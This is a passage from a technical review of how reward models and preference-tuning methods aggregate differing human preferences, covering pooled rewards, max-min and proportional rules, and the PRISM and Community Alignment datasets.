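| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

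At a majority-to-minority ratio of only 2:1, the pooled reward's accuracy for the minority fell below chance. The max-min model did better for the minority and was not visibly worse for the majority.

However, EM seems to have learned its rewards from evenly split groups, so the fairest comparison is with the pooled model at 1:1. The second group's advantage is then about 4 points instead of 12. GPT-4 judged only 50 prompts per comparison, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment also doesn't show whether EM could find a minority that made up one eleventh of the people, which is when the method would matter most.

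*MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and that using several reward models with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation.

### Correcting the average

Shirali and colleagues defend average reward instead. Since anonymous comparisons don't determine it, they ask how much information about annotators would be enough.

Their cheaper method needs pairs of answers from the same person, but not the person's type. Pooling goes wrong because it treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability for their average reward gap. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap between $a$ and $b$, and $V$ is the variance of that gap across people, a better approximation is

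$$P(a\succ b)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

To estimate $V$, let $J$ be the probability that one person would prefer $a$ to $b$ on two separate occasions. Then $J-P(a\succ b)^2$ is the variance of people's choice probabilities, and dividing it by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$ gives an approximate variance for their reward gaps. Each person's two answers in the data can be about different prompts, because a model trained on such pairs can predict $J$ for any comparison.

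In a synthetic test with three types of people, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise with a low average reward. The corrected version moved toward the two options with the highest average reward, and did even better when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory recommends.

The correction can also overshoot. In the running example with a 55% share for mode 1, the true average gap between $x$ and $y$ is 0.20. Pooling gives an estimate of 0.15, while the correction gives about 0.38, even with unlimited data. The formula accounts for the spread of the gaps but not their skew, which matters when two modes have gaps of opposite sign.

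A second method recovers the average exactly but requires an answer from every type of person on every comparison. It keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one person from each of two modes compares $x$ with $z$. Both pick $x$ 16.0% of the time and both pick $z$ 23.8% of the time, so the method discards the remaining 60% of the data. The log of the ratio 16.0/23.8 is −0.4, which is the sum of the two modes' reward gaps, and dividing by two gives the average gap of −0.2.

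Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy. They also tested the agreement method on Llama-3-8B, with simulated people who preferred long, short or medium-length text. It raised the policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they kept drawing new answers to each comparison until all three types agreed, so the result doesn't account for the discarded data.

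They suggest a more efficient method: learn a reward for each type, average the rewards and relabel the data with the result. The engineer can choose any weights for the average, including the target share of each type in the mixture.

### Giving each group its share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to rules that let a narrow majority decide everything. If 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% another, a model that maximises the pooled reward always gives the first. They want the probability of each answer to reflect the share of people who like it best, as in the third row of the table of rules. One way to do this exactly is to pick a person at random and give their favourite answer, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship.

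Comparisons alone don't reveal those shares. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and 55% of people are in mode 1. Then $x$ beats $y$, $x$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $y$, each by 55% to 45%. A different population would give identical results:

- 10% rank the options $x\succ z\succ y$.
- 45% rank them $x\succ y\succ z$.
- 45% rank them $z\succ y\succ x$.

In that population, 45% of people like $z$ best, while nobody does in the original one. Kim and colleagues therefore use the option's worst win rate against any rival, which is an upper bound on the share of people who like it best, and give each option a probability proportional to that rate. Here the worst win rates are 55% for $x$ and 45% for both $y$ and $z$, which gives probabilities of 38%, 31% and 31%. Whichever population is the real one, each option's probability is at least 69% of the share of people who like it best.

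The bound depends on the assumption that nobody makes mistakes. With the noisy answers of the running example, the worst win rate of $x$ is only 48.4%, below its true share of 55%. The rule then gives $z$ the highest probability, although it is nobody's favourite.

Proportionality also makes recommendations less popular. Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how often each method's recommendation beat a random film. The pooled reward won 77.8% of the time but gave no probability to some people's favourites. The proportional rule won 59.9% of the time, and every film got at least 49% of its proper share. The developer can adjust a setting to move between the two, but no rule can both guarantee each group some representation and always choose an option that beats every other head to head.

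The proportional rule limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share $w$ of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above $(1+w)/2$ by doing so.

### What can go wrong with the weights

Every rule that trades one mode's reward against another's depends on the rewards being comparable. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data equally well. This excludes the worst-off rule, whose choice changes when a mode's unknown zero point shifts. Errors in scale can still distort the average by reducing a noisier group's influence.

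An engineer could set the zero points by measuring each mode's gain over the starting model, but the choice then depends on that model. Suppose the starting model always gives $x$. Switching to $z$ would lower mode 1's reward by 0.8, so a rule that favors the mode with the smallest gain would keep $x$, even though $x$ gives mode 2 no reward.

A very small mode can also determine the choice under the worst-off rule. Suppose EM finds a third mode with 1% of the data, which gives $z$ a reward of −1 and the other options 1. The lowest reward for $z$ is then −1, while $x$ and $y$ each have a lowest reward of 0. The rule therefore picks $x$ or $y$ instead of the compromise $z$, and either mode 1 or mode 2 gets a reward of 0. The averages hardly change, and $z$ still has the highest one when modes 1 and 2 divide the rest of the data 55 to 45. The third mode may be a real minority with a strong objection,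 or it may be a few careless annotators. Ignoring modes below some minimum share would protect against careless annotators but would also exclude a real minority of that size.

Small modes are also the hardest to estimate. If one mode supplies 5% of the comparisons and another 95%, the standard error of the small mode's reward gaps is about 4.4 times as large, even if every answer has the correct label and the true gaps are the same size. The worst-off rule makes this worse because it is based on the lowest estimate, so a mode whose reward the learner has underestimated by chance is more likely to determine what the system does. Target shares have a similar problem, because raising a mode's weight from 5% to 30% also raises the influence of its errors.

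Shirali and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a social and policy question as well as a technical one. For example, a policymaker may have good reason to give extra weight to disadvantaged people.

### What real populations look like

Two datasets record who gave each answer, so some of these assumptions can be checked on real people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a sliding scale. The dataset includes UK and US samples that roughly match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Everyone in the full sample speaks English, and it still skews white, Western and educated.

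Kirk and colleagues used it to test how much the choice of annotators matters. They drew groups from the US sample, found the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. When 100 white participants chose, their model suited the whole sample slightly better than the one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-white participants worse, so an average can hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the few they saw.

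The sliding scale may not solve the problem of measuring how much people care. Kirk and colleagues caution that its ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are, since one person's 80 may be another's 60.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the other dataset, Community Alignment, which is larger. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. People chose the best of four responses. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, and the median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

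Zhang and colleagues also separately surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries, offering responses that reflected secular or traditional values and responses that emphasised self-expression or security. Opinions varied widely within every country, but people's average scores formed a single peak near the middle instead of separate clusters. On these two dimensions, a continuous spread of rewards looks more realistic than a few sharply different modes, although averaging each person's answers over several prompts could blur some clusters.

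The survey shows that no choice of weights can recover preferences people couldn't express because the options never included the responses they wanted. When the researchers drew four responses from the same language model, 60–80% of the sets contained no response that favoured traditional values or none that favoured security. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment.

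Target shares based on a census would work best if demographic traits predicted people's modes. In PRISM, identity helped predict which topics people raised. About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But people with different backgrounds often asked similar questions, and these effects concern the topics people chose, not the responses they preferred.

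Research on how people label texts suggests that individual differences matter more than demographic ones. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models couldn't reliably predict an annotator's labels from demographic traits alone. They did better with an identifier for each annotator, and adding the traits to the identifier didn't help further. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work which found that differences between individuals often exceed those between demographic groups.

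If the same holds for chatbot preferences, census weights will correct only a small part of the imbalance. Suppose 60% of younger people and 50% of older people are in mode 1. Reducing younger people from 80% of the weight to 40% would change mode 1's share only from 58% to 54%. Asking the affected people a few questions would then set the shares better than matching their ages.

Both datasets could test parts of a multi-source mixture. An engineer could treat the countries in Community Alignment as sources, fit shared rewards with separate mixing coefficients, and check the predictions on people left out of the fit. The dataset's repeated prompts and many answers per person would help, though the countries differ in language as well as population. PRISM could test whether ratings and stated priorities from the same people imply the same modes. Neither dataset contains demonstrations that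 a robot could learn from, so they can't test the joint model of demonstrations and comparisons. They also don't independently record anyone's true mode, so a mixture that predicts new answers well could still have the wrong modes or shares.
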